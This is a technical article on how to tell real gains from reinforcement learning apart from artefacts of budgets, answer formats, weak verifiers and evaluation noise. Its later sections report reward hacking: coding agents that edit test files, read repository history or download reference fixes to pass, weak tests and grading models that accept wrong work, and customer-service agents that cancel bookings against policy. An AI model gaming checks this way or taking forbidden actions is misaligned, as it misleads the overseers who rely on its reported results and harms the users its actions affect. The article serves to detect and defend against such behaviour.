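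Testing at several budgets shows more than one large rerun. *SWE-Master* raised the turn limit in stages from 25 to 150 and found that the model trained by reinforcement learning consistently outperformed the one trained only by imitation. Both curves levelled off beyond about 125 turns, so a few dozen more turns would probably not have let the imitation model catch up. This is better evidence of improved work than the 3.6-point gain at a single limit. But the total context stayed at 128,000 tokens, so the test doesn't rule out a shortage of tokens.

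A larger budget helps only if the model was running out. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents keep extending their own programs, only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the models, the typical failed step used between 24% and 37% of its allotted time. The agents mostly stopped because they had assessed the work as complete, so raising their limit would test very little. Researchers can check the log of end states to decide whether a rerun is worthwhile.

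Agents with money left to spend may not benefit from spending it. *PatchBench* (2026), which tests repairs of security flaws, gave three agents a budget of $25 per task, saved their patches after every $5 spent, and found that the budget did not limit their results. Saving the work at intervals costs less than running the agents separately at each limit, but the results may differ slightly, because an agent that knows it has $25 may plan differently from one that has $5.

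### Equal numbers of attempts

The number of attempts at each problem is also a budget, and Tu and colleagues criticize papers that give the trained model many attempts and the starting model only one or five. Suppose a model solves each problem in 30% of its attempts. It scores 30% with one attempt per problem and 83% with five if only one has to succeed, so an unchanged model can appear to have improved greatly.

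They re-evaluated several released models with the same verifier and matched limits, averaging scores over 32 attempts. On 2024 AIME problems, Open-RS3 scored 30.9% instead of the reported 46.7%, and STILL-3 scored 31.5% instead of 39.3%. But one of Nvidia's models scored 85.7% on another competition set, higher than the 79.3% its developers had reported.

These differences reflect unequal budgets as well as changes in prompts, scoring rules and test versions. They are also differences in the trained models' scores, not in their lead over the starting models, so they don't measure how much of any gain would disappear. Tu and colleagues estimate that the random seed and sampling settings alone can move a score by three to five points on sets as small as AIME. They recommend giving both models the same budget, plotting accuracy against the number of attempts, and repeating the evaluation with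 at least three seeds.

### Supplying the answer format

A model can also finish its work and get no credit because the grader doesn't find the answer. On many tests, a program called an answer extractor searches the model's text for the final answer. If the extractor reads only answers inside a box, it counts a correct answer in an ordinary sentence as missing. A model that learns to use the box will then score higher with the same answers.

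Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect in four pairs of released 7-billion-parameter models. The trained models had learned from mathematics problems, but the tests were three sets of multiple-choice questions about other subjects. Each model answered up to 500 questions per set under two prompts, one of which asked for the answer in a box. Lyu then scored the stored answers twice, once with extractors copied from public code and once with an extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer in the box or in the text.

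Training appeared to raise accuracy by an average of 22.5 points with the public extractors, but the gain was 4.0 points with the extractor that treated both forms alike. About 82% of the apparent gain came from a change in answer format. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, one pair's gain fell from 30.6 points to 9.8.

The difference arises because the trained models box their answers more often than the starting models. Among outputs with an answer that Lyu's extractor could read, 26.6% of the starting models' outputs contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. On mathematics questions, where both already boxed nearly every answer, extractors that read only the box showed almost no format gain.

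Lyu also checked whether the new extractor was causing the result by having language models extract the answers from the questions and responses, without seeing the correct answers. With this method, the share of the gain due to format was 77%. The language models found answers in about a tenth of the responses where the extractor had found none, and these answers were more often right for the trained models. The estimate therefore depends somewhat on how answers are extracted, but format accounts for most of the gain with either method.

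Asking the earlier model for the right format doesn't guarantee that it will use it. When the prompt asked for a boxed answer, the format share was still 79%, because the trained models followed the request more often than the earlier model did. A developer who uses this test should check how many of the earlier model's answers the grader can read, and rescore the stored answers with a more lenient extractor.

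The 82% covers only comparisons with a clear apparent gain, not reinforcement learning in general, and including the other comparisons lowers it to 75%. Nearly all of the 82% comes from extractors that check the box first, which Lyu chose to apply to these tests. With an extractor that also searches the text for letters, the format share was 56%. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by another method, it was 2.1%, because the starting model already used the box when asked. Lyu didn't reproduce any published evaluation, so the study doesn't show how much of a particular published gain is due to format.

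With another prompt, the format share was only 31% for one pair on one test. The remaining gain was still not mainly better knowledge, because the starting model had stated no readable answer in 45% of its outputs and most of the gain came from stating one at all. A gain corrected for format can therefore still include the effect of finishing more often.

Lyu recommends that developers name the extractor behind each score, report how often it finds an answer in the starting model's outputs, and rescore the stored outputs with a second extractor. These steps don't require another training run.

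### Reminders and blank answers

For agents that use tools, the equivalent of a format instruction is a reminder to submit. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) describes a small model that advises a larger coding agent. After step 100 of 150, the adviser receives a warning that unsubmitted work will be lost. It should then recommend submitting if the agent's changes address the problem or the agent is stuck in a loop.

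To use such a reminder as a test, the developer gives it to both models at the same point in the same tasks. If the earlier model submits nearly as often as the later one and its patches pass nearly as often, training mainly taught the later model something that a sentence in the prompt could supply. If the earlier model submits more than it did without the reminder but its patches mostly fail, its unfinished work was probably poor, or the reminder made it stop too soon. Grading its work at cut-off in the run without a reminder can help show which explanation is right.

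Both models also need the same tools. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, a first set of reading, search and editing tools raised the pass rate by 13.7% relative to the same model without them. Later additions prepared the patch for submission and reminded the model to reserve steps for it. Removing all the added tools and reminders from the trained model lowered its pass rate by up to 7.7 points. A comparison that gives only the trained model this support would count part of the support's effect as learning.

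The factual questions that models leave blank, described earlier, raise a similar problem, which Tu and colleagues call attempt inflation. In a family of 32-billion-parameter models, the ordinary model left 2,492 questions unanswered and the one trained by reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both answered, their accuracy was 17.4% and 17.1%, respectively. Tu and colleagues therefore want every accuracy score reported with the number of blanks and the accuracy on questions that both models answered.

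They didn't ask the ordinary model to guess on the questions it had left blank. That test would be the closest equivalent of forced submission, and would show whether the model could have answered any of them correctly. Unlike an unfinished patch, however, a blank may be a sensible decision. If a wrong answer does harm, it is useful for a model to decline to guess, and its score under forced guessing would measure its performance in a use that nobody may want.

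### The invented run, graded at cut-off

In the invented training run, the earlier model left 500 attempts unfinished and the trained model left 150. Suppose the developer ran the verifier on the artifacts from these unfinished attempts, and 100 of the earlier model's passed and 12 of the trained model's passed.

| Invented example | Earlier model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted and right | 250 | 408 | 158 |
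| Unfinished but right | 100 | 12 | −88 |
| All right artifacts | 350 | 420 | 70 |
| Score, submissions only | 0.250 | 0.408 | 0.158 |
| Score, all artifacts | 0.350 | 0.420 | 0.070 |

The gain shrinks from 0.158 to 0.070. More than half of it, 0.088, came from the trained model more often submitting work that the earlier model could already do. The remaining 0.070 is probably real, since its standard error is about 0.022 if all attempts are independent. It means the trained model more often has a working artifact when the budget runs out. The trained model may have become better at the repairs or only faster, and rerunning the earlier model with a larger budget would help distinguish the two.

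The gain could shrink further if the cut-off interrupted edits to work that had been correct. At the cut-off, the earlier model has 400 failing artifacts and the trained model has 138. If one in twenty of these had been correct shortly before and were counted as correct, the earlier model would score 0.370 and the trained model about 0.427, a gain of about 0.057. The correction raises the earlier model's score more because more of its attempts ended at the limit.

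Real work has budgets too, so for a user who receives only submitted work, 0.158 is the right measure of what training achieved. But it doesn't show whether the model got better at the task, and it may not apply to a user with a larger budget. The developer should report both figures, with the budget next to them.

The comparison can also show a remedy that needs no training. If the user's software can collect the code at cut-off and has good tests to sort it, the earlier model delivers 350 working artifacts per 1,000 attempts, and training adds 70. Without such tests, collecting everything is less attractive, because the earlier model's 100 extra correct artifacts come with up to 400 wrong ones.

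## Checking submitted work with tests that training never used

So far, a right artifact has meant one that passes the training verifier, which was always correct in the invented run. Real verifiers make mistakes, and training makes the model more likely to produce whatever they accept. Correctness once submitted can therefore rise because the work is better or because the model produces more wrong work that the verifier accepts. To tell these apart, the developer needs a held-out artifact check, a test of the submitted work that played no part in the training reward.

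In an example from *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a weekly report with a completion rate of 92%, but the source data give 78%. A verifier that only checks that the file exists passes the report, and a language model that judges the report as a whole may pass it too. A program that recalculates the rate from the source data finds the error.

### Wrong work that passes the tests

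Liu and colleagues found the weak software tests mentioned earlier by auditing 17,861 repair tasks from three public collections. Every task had passed the usual check that its tests fail on the faulty code and pass on the reference patch. This check tries only two versions of the code, so it reveals little about how the tests treat other patches. Liu and colleagues therefore had a language model write plausible but wrong patches from the task description alone, and scored them with the program that computes the training reward. A wrong patch earned full reward on 5,351 tasks, or 30%.

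In one of these tasks, a function was supposed to invert a black-and-white image by flipping every pixel. The only test that decided the reward called the function and ignored the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed. The audit also tried correct patches that differed from the reference and found the tests too strict on 3,143 tasks (17.6%). In one case, a program's help text lacked an option. A patch that added the option to the printed text failed because the test also required the function to return the text.

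A language model decided which patches were wrong, so some of the verdicts may be mistaken. The true share of weak tests could also be higher than 30%, because the model may have missed wrong patches that pass.

Liu and colleagues then examined whether strengthening the tests improves training. The language model tightened the weak tests or added new ones. The reference patch still had to pass, and each new requirement had to follow from the task description or the project's established behaviour. They trained one copy of their 4-billion-parameter model with the original tests and another with the strengthened tests, on the same 4,889 tasks.

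| Same 4,889 tasks | Original tests | Strengthened tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks mastered by step 250 (all eight attempts pass) | 40.9% | 29.0% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | at most 55.5% through step 350 | 59.1% at step 200 |

The model that looked less successful in training did better on tasks that neither model had trained on. The 3.6-point difference is larger than the roughly two points by which repeated runs of one recipe varied in the paper's other experiments, although most of the paper's comparisons used only one run of each version. The 11.9-point gap in mastered tasks does not directly count false successes, because the two models also learned different things. Counting them would require running the strengthened tests on the patches from the model trained with the original tests.

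*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that the type of error depends on what the verifier checks. Tests for code mostly err by accepting wrong programs. Verifiers that compare a final answer with a known one mostly err by rejecting right answers in an unexpected form, and on mathematics problems they reject about 7% to 14% of right answers on average. In one of the studies, weak tests raised training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20.

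### Building an independent check

The developer should write the check before training starts, because a check written after reading the trained model's output will tend to cover the faults that someone happened to notice in that model. Besides keeping the check out of the reward, the developer should avoid using it to choose training data, settings or the checkpoint to release, since those choices would partly favor a model that happens to suit the check.

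After both models have attempted the same tasks, the developer saves every artifact, including those from attempts that were cut off, and allows no further changes to them. Otherwise someone may fix a trivial fault in the trained model's work and leave the same fault in the earlier model's. The check must also stay fixed. Feng and colleagues freeze theirs before using it, so that an apparent gain can't come from a change in the standard.

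Reviewers, including grading models, shouldn't know which model made an artifact. In *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write and repair web pages. They removed comments and text that wouldn't appear on screen before a grading model saw a page. They also showed each pair of pages in both orders, because grading models can favour whichever page comes first.

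Before relying on the check, the developer should try it on work whose quality is already known. Feng and colleagues use correct work, work with a planted error, and near misses. They accept a repair to a check only if the repaired check still handles every earlier case correctly. Language models label these cases, though, and a wrong label would stay in the collection just as a right one would.

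Correct work is as important in this trial as faulty work. OpenAI warns that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change and not to accept every valid solution. New tests can also be too strict. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference patch.

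A trial on known work gives two error rates. Write a for the share of wrong artifacts that the check accepts, r for the share of right artifacts that it rejects, and t for the true share of right artifacts. Then

share that passes = a + (1 − a − r) × t.

If the check accepts the same fraction of wrong work (a) and rejects the same fraction of correct work (r) for both models, it shrinks a real gain but can't create one. For example, with a = 0.05 and r = 0.10, a true gain of 0.040 shows up as 0.034. But the error rates can change during training. If a rises from 0.05 to 0.13 while the share of work that is correct (t) stays at 0.32, the score rises by about 0.054 even though the work hasn't improved. Testing the check on old examples won't reveal this, so the developer should also examine by hand a sample of the trained model's work that passed. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that correctly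 rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

### Choosing a kind of check

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests of the same requirements | Work that succeeds only on the cases used in training | Requirements that neither set of tests covers |
| Stronger tests | Wrong solutions that the old tests accepted | Right solutions that differ from the reference |
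| Second grading model | Errors peculiar to the training verifier | Errors that both graders make |
| Recomputation from source data | Wrong figures and wrong records | Poor reasoning or presentation |
| Expert review | Work that functions but that nobody would want to use | Faults that need many tests to find, and matters on which experts disagree |

Hidden tests are most useful when they use the work differently from the training tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The tests visible to the agents checked each feature separately, while the hidden tests combined them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, while a hidden test does both in one query. The hidden tests added no requirements, and a reference program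 passed both sets.

Nearly every agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code scored about 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how it searched for a solution. The larger gaps grew with program size, by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small programs also had large gaps.

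Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap, but a solution can also fail a hidden test through an honest mistake. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes the same point about visible and hidden tests, and counts a solution as cheating only after examining its code. It also calculates the cheating rate only among solutions that pass the visible tests, since a model that never passes them would otherwise appear never to cheat. The same denominator suits a held-out check of a training run. The developer should measure what share of the artifacts that pass the training verifier also pass the hidden check, and investigate intent separately.

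When work has a definite result, such as the completion rate in Feng and colleagues' report, recomputing it is the easiest independent check. This works even if the training verifier was a language model that scored confident prose too highly, because the recomputation doesn't use the report's prose. For the same reason, it can't show whether the report answers the reader's question.

### Changes that nobody asked for

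A verifier can confirm that the requested change happened but miss another change made alongside it. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examines this problem in two widely used sets of agent tasks. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena uses a business website. Abrich edited correct runs by hand and examined the stored data separately from the verifier.

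In one AppWorld task, the agent has to request money from three coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. Abrich repeated the last request, so one coworker received two. The verifier still gave full reward, because it matched requests to people without counting them. Repeating the last action added data in 5 of the 16 kinds of task he tried, and the verifier accepted the duplicate in two of those kinds, which covered six tasks. A test that counted the new records rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs.

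WorkArena's verifier accepted all 36 valid runs in which Abrich filled in a field that the task hadn't mentioned. The website records such a change only in the open page, and submitting the form replaces that page with a new one. When the verifier ran after every entry, it caught many of these changes but still passed all eight runs in which a text or reference field was filled in last.

The AppWorld verifier rejected all 168 edited runs with missing or wrong work, so its weakness was specific to extra changes. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code, and the counts don't show how often agents make such changes on their own. But 29 failed runs in AppWorld's earlier results did make the same payment request twice.

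Three published training methods use AppWorld tasks that include the dinner payments. Their reward is the same with or without a duplicate payment, so training neither encourages nor discourages duplicates directly. If a trained model retried more often than the earlier one, the score wouldn't show the harm. A held-out check for agents that change records should therefore compare the whole stored state before and after the attempt.

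### When the verifier is a language model

For open-ended questions, developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a grading model applies to each answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Each subject had one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but only for evaluation.

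They measure how much of what the model has just learned is false. Every 25 updates, they find the criteria that the training verifier now accepts but didn't accept at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is

(weight of newly accepted criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly accepted criteria).

If a model gains three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%.

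| Exploitation rate | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science questions | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weak verifier looked much better before training, when it wrongly accepted about 10% of all medical criteria. Part of the difference comes from the measure itself, because a grader whose verdicts vary between checkpoints will newly accept some criteria by mistake, and these make up a large share of the few criteria that change. The rise from 39% to 65% is therefore better evidence of a growing problem than the level at any one point.

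HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, supports this reading. The model trained with the weak verifier reached its best score, 0.293, at step 200. By step 450 it had lost 25% of its gain over the original model, although its training reward was still high. The model trained with the strong verifier kept improving and reached 0.316 at the last checkpoint. A developer who picked the weak-verifier checkpoint with the highest training reward would have chosen one of the last checkpoints instead of the better one at step 200.

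Replacing the weak verifier with a strong one reduced the errors to about a seventh, but they were of the same kinds and in similar proportions. Both verifiers accepted, for example, answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or were merely on the right topic. A second grading model may therefore repeat the first one's mistakes.

Adding more graders helps less than their number suggests. If k graders make errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

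k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were worth 3.51, and shared errors remained across model families, prompts and training seeds. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel may have such errors too, although its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

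The rubric can also leave something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained using the strong verifier. Grading models that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Any other grader that uses the same rubric will probably miss this decline, so at least one check should judge the answer without the rubric.

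### Asking experts

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, compared software tests with the judgement of people who maintain the software. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted. The maintainers did not know which patches came from a model.

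The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how strict or inconsistent such reviews can be. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still 24.2 points below the models' test scores on average, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches were only untidy, while others broke other code or didn't fix the bug. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share of patches that passed the tests rose a great deal, but so did the share that passed despite a basic fault.

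METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, since they had no chance to respond to a review as a human programmer would. The study covers models released up to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The 68% baseline is also uncertain by about seven points because it rests on only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Someone judging a training run can avoid most of these difficulties by giving the same reviewers both models' patches, mixed with some known good ones, so that the reviewers' strictness affects both models alike.

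Experts are expensive, so some developers turn experts' standards into a reusable test. In Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, maintainers spend about 40 hours per task defining what they would accept in their own projects. A grader then applies their criteria to new patches, and a patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition reports that this test wrongly accepts 81% fewer patches than SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified.

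Choubey and colleagues had designers choose between pairs of pages without knowing which model had made each page, and never used these choices in the reward. But they also used the designers' judgements to help choose which automatic measures could enter the reward. A measure had to agree with the designers on at least 85% of pairs, react when someone damaged the relevant feature, resist pages built to fool it, and give stable results. Only 7 of 16 measures of the displayed page and 6 of 10 rubric dimensions qualified.

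They report two gaps. While working, the model could run a design checker that covered some of the measures with relaxed limits. Hidden graders later applied all of the measures with the real limits. On familiar kinds of task, the checker's score was 0.06 higher than the graders' score for the measures that both covered. The relaxed limits alone could explain some of that gap, so a widening gap would be clearer evidence that the model was fitting the checker.

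The other gap is between the gain in reward and the gain in the designers' judgement. It was 0.040 on familiar kinds of task, 0.045 on new kinds and 0.06 on tasks from other sources, against a limit of 0.05 set in advance. The designers preferred the trained model's pages to the original model's in 60.0% of 400 comparisons on new kinds of task, with a 95% interval of 55.1% to 64.7%. That interval is wide enough that a gap of 0.045 isn't clearly different from one of 0.06. The result does suggest that people could see most of the gain the reward measured, but the evidence would be stronger if the designers had played no part in choosing the reward.

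### The invented run under a hidden check

In the invented training run, 350 of the earlier model's artifacts and 420 of the trained model's passed the training verifier, including those saved at cut-off. Suppose 315 of the earlier model's and 336 of the trained model's also pass a hidden check.

| Invented example | Earlier model | Trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the training verifier | 350 | 420 | 70 |
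| Also pass the hidden check | 315 | 336 | 21 |
| Pass the verifier but fail the hidden check | 35 | 84 | 49 |
| Share confirmed by the hidden check | 90% | 80% | −10 points |
| Score under the hidden check | 0.315 | 0.336 | 0.021 |

The gain was 0.158 when only submissions counted and 0.070 when unfinished work counted too. It is now 0.021, because 49 of the trained model's 70 additional passes are artifacts that fail the hidden check. If all 1,000 attempts by each model were independent, the standard error would be

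√(0.315 × 0.685/1,000 + 0.336 × 0.664/1,000) ≈ 0.021.

The 95% interval then runs from about −0.02 to +0.06. The work may not have improved, but the data don't rule out a useful gain.

The fall in the confirmed share from 90% to 80% is much clearer, at about four standard errors. A user who accepts whatever passes the original tests will now accept 84 faulty artifacts instead of 35. The share could have fallen without any change in the trained model's habits if its new passes came from tasks with weaker tests. Comparing the two models' confirmed shares on tasks that both pass would help rule this out.

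All of this assumes the hidden check is right. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, larger test sets rejected programs that the original tests had accepted, but inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong. If half of the 35 rejected artifacts and half of the 84 were good, the gain would be about 0.046. The developer should therefore have someone inspect a sample of the rejected artifacts from each model.

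A sample of the work that failed the training verifier also needs inspection, because the verifier may have rejected good work. Among the patches that had failed the tests, METR's maintainers found an acceptable one for only 1 of 27 issues. Such errors are more common with answers to mathematics problems.

### Comparing the models task by task

The standard error of 0.021 is naive because it treats the five attempts at each task as independent, although they tend to pass or fail together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends taking the difference between the models' scores on each task instead.

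Let d be the trained model's passes minus the earlier model's, divided by the five attempts. The gain is the mean of d over the 200 tasks, and

standard error = (standard deviation of d) / √200.

This keeps the attempts at a task together and removes differences in difficulty that affect both models equally. The result can be smaller or larger than the naive figure. Each of the invented patterns below gives 315 and 336 confirmed artifacts.

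| How the 200 tasks changed (invented) | Gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 45 tasks gained one pass, 24 lost one, 131 stayed the same | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| 21 tasks gained five passes, 17 lost five, one gained one, 161 stayed the same | 0.021 | 0.031 |

In the top row, the gain is 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real. In the bottom row, training helped a lot on some tasks and did as much harm on others, so a new set of tasks could easily show a loss. A reader who sees only the totals can't distinguish the two cases.

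More attempts at the same tasks reduce only part of the uncertainty in a model's score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise caused by variation in the model's answers from noise caused by the choice of questions. Miller works out a case in which the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1. In that case, even unlimited attempts per question remove only two-thirds of the score's variance, and only adding questions reduces the rest.

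Tasks can also be related. Many software tasks come from the same project, and a model that learns one project's conventions may improve on all of its tasks. Miller recommends treating related tasks as a cluster, and found that doing so tripled the standard error on one reading test.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tested a change to a small coding agent, without further training the model, by running the original and changed agents four times on each of 128 tasks. The changed agent passed 118 of its 512 runs and the original passed 97, a gain of 4.1 percentage points. That is 2.9 standard deviations of run-to-run variation, so the two agents very probably differ on these tasks. But the tasks came from 19 projects, and three of them supplied most of the gain. When runs were clustered by project, the p-value was 0.04, above the limit of 0.025 fixed beforehand, so the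 evidence for a gain on other projects was weaker.

Smaller gains take more test data to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about nine complete runs per agent to detect a gain of two points, and 36 to detect one point. In the invented run, the developer needs a standard error of about 0.0075 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.021. If the naive standard error, also 0.021, were right, reaching 0.0075 would take nearly eight times as much data.

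### How repeated use spoils a check

A hidden check gradually loses its independence if developers keep using it to make decisions. This happens most simply when they test several versions and keep the best. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, each new version of the agent first had to beat the others on a set of 48 tasks. If five versions were exactly as good as the original, the best of them would still lead it by 2.4 points on average, by luck. Three winners led the original by 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 points on those tasks, but on new tasks their differences from it were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points.

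Even the +4.10 came from tasks already used to test the previous version. The developers had seen those results before building this version, which weakens the evidence even though nobody trained on the tasks or copied their answers. They concluded that any further test of it would need unused tasks.

A check is still worth using during training, because it can reveal a decline that the reward doesn't show. Liu and colleagues stopped giving their model tasks that it had mastered, and counted those tasks as solved from then on in their adjusted reward curve. Between steps 250 and 450, this reward fell by only 3.4%, while the 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell by 13.4% of its value. The model was forgetting how to solve tasks it had mastered. On a sample of tasks mastered by step 350, its mean reward fell from about 0.95 at that step to about 0.85 at step 500.

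Liu and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified to choose which checkpoint to report, and kept SWE-bench Pro for the final test. One of their improvements raised the overall score on Verified but not on Pro. Training on carefully selected tasks, instead of one unfiltered collection, took the best model from 62.0% to 65.0% on Verified. On the first version of Pro it scored 38.3% either way, and on the second it went from 60.5% to 59.7%. Choosing the checkpoint on Verified may have exaggerated the gain there. The selected tasks may also have helped only with Python, the one language in the training data, since the score on the Python part of Pro's second version rose from 64.8% to 68.1%.

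## Finding shortcuts to a passing submission

Hidden tests check the submission but not how the model produced it. If a coding agent finds a project's published fix and copies it, the patch will probably pass every hidden test, even though the model didn't work out the fix itself. To detect this, someone has to examine the attempt as well as its result.

Three changes in behaviour can each both raise mean reward and shorten attempts, so looking at the score and the length curve is not enough to tell them apart.

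| Change | What the attempt looks like | How to count the pass |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting the same work sooner | The artifact is finished at about the same step, and fewer steps follow | As a pass |
| Checking less before submitting | The model runs fewer tests after its last edit | As a pass, if the artifact also passes the hidden check |
| Passing without doing the task | The model finds the answer ready-made or interferes with the grading | As zero |

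Cim and colleagues found that coding agents tend to keep working long after they have a correct patch, so submitting sooner is often harmless. Saved copies of the artifact show whether the trained model has only dropped these extra steps. If it stops ten steps after its last edit instead of twenty, and its patches pass the hidden check as often as before, it has learned when to stop.

### When the model checks less

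*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* gives figures for the decline in testing mentioned earlier. The model trained on the same 1,058 tasks twice, and the table compares the first ten updates of each pass.

| Test runs per attempt | First pass | Second pass | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 2.87 | 1.58 | −45% |
| GRPO with hints about the principle of the repair | 3.16 | 1.78 | −44% |
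| The same hints, plus testing tools and reminders | 2.83 | 1.21 | −57% |

The decline also occurred under plain GRPO, so the hints and tools can't be the only cause. The model may have needed fewer tests for tasks it had already seen. It also had few turns to spare, since attempts under plain GRPO averaged 52 of the 60 turns allowed.

The model tested less after plain GRPO, but its average score on three benchmarks rose from 31.1% before training to 35.3%. Still, some of the tests it skipped would probably have been useful. When Tang and colleagues changed the tool that prepares a patch so that it ran related tests automatically, the pass rate rose by 6.3% relative to the same model without the change. That comparison used 184 attempts on each side and included other small changes.

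Training can also increase checking. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter coding model and compared 420 attempts from the start of one run with 420 from the end. The share of attempts that ran the test suite rose from 85.0% to 93.6%, and the share that reread a file after editing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%. The average attempt grew from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens. The model had a limit of 200,000 tokens, about three times the limit in the other study, so it was under less pressure to skip tests. The two studies also measure different things, and a model can run tests in more of its attempts while running fewer in each.

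### Short attempts that taught the model less

A training setup can itself supply a shortcut. Tang and colleagues tried near-answer hints, which named the file, function and variables to change and stated the edit. The hints raised success in training and shortened the average attempt by 40.8%, from 32,212 to 19,082 tokens. Without them, the model averaged 32.7%, against 35.3% for plain GRPO, although a chart of the training results would have made it seem to be solving more tasks with less effort.

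Plain GRPO made eight attempts per task and the hinted model only four, which could account for some of that gap. The model trained with hints about the principle of the repair is a fairer comparison, because it also made four attempts per task. These hints explained why a repair works without naming files or code. They shortened attempts by only 14.5%, and the trained model averaged 38.3% without them. Each version had only one training run, so part of the difference could be luck.

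Tang and colleagues suggest that the near-answer hints let the model skip finding the relevant code and deciding how to change it, both of which it later had to do alone. The hints also left the model less to learn from, because all four attempts passed in 27.5% of groups, compared with 13.8% under the other hints.

### Passing without a repair

While developing their system, Du and colleagues found several ways an attempt could pass without a genuine repair. They measured how often these occurred before they added defences.

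| Problem before the defences | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the repository's history | 4.6–20.5% | not stated |
| The agent edited test files | 2.4–19.4% | not stated |
| The agent downloaded the reference fix | 1.9% | not stated |
| The grader applied the reference patch itself | 2.5% | inspected tasks |

They also found graders that needed network access and projects that had not been built completely, but give no rates for these.

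Because the denominators are missing, the same rate could represent different counts. In the invented training run, 20.5% of the trained model's attempts would be 205 attempts, while 20.5% of its passing submissions would be about 84. The rates for agents also count actions rather than undeserved passes. A repository's history can contain the fix, but programmers often read the history for legitimate reasons. An agent may also read it or edit a test and still fail.

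If the grader applies the reference patch, even an honest attempt can pass without a repair, so the task rewards only finishing. If 2.5% of tasks had this flaw, the invented run would contain five of them, and each model would make 25 attempts at them in total. If the models submitted as often on these tasks as on the rest, the earlier model would pass about 12 times and the trained model about 21.

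Du and colleagues hid the repository's history during each attempt, restricted network access, withheld the tests until grading and reversed any edits to test files. They also removed the tasks with faulty graders. A developer can compare a trained model with an earlier one by running both again with the same defences. If the trained model's score falls much further, it relied more on the leaks that the defences closed. But like the audit for altered proofs described earlier, these defences cover only the tricks that someone has foreseen.

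### Forbidden actions in a polite conversation

When an agent changes records, a passing attempt may include an action the rules forbid. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, measured this in customer-service agents built on two released models, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version. The study examined finished agents rather than a training run, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning makes such actions more common.

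The agents served simulated airline and retail customers on the tau2-bench benchmark. In 60 of 540 conversations without added safeguards (11.1%), the agent made what Im calls a premature commitment. It changed the database in a task that required leaving it unchanged, for example by cancelling a reservation against the airline's policy. All but two of these cases came from the airline tasks, which more often call for a refusal.

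Two people then labelled 120 conversations from the wider study, including some with safeguards, and confirmed 11 premature commitments. Grading models that read the conversation without the policy document passed between 6 and 11 of these. With the document, the weaker grading models still passed 10 or 11. The strongest failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the two people had judged correct in every respect.

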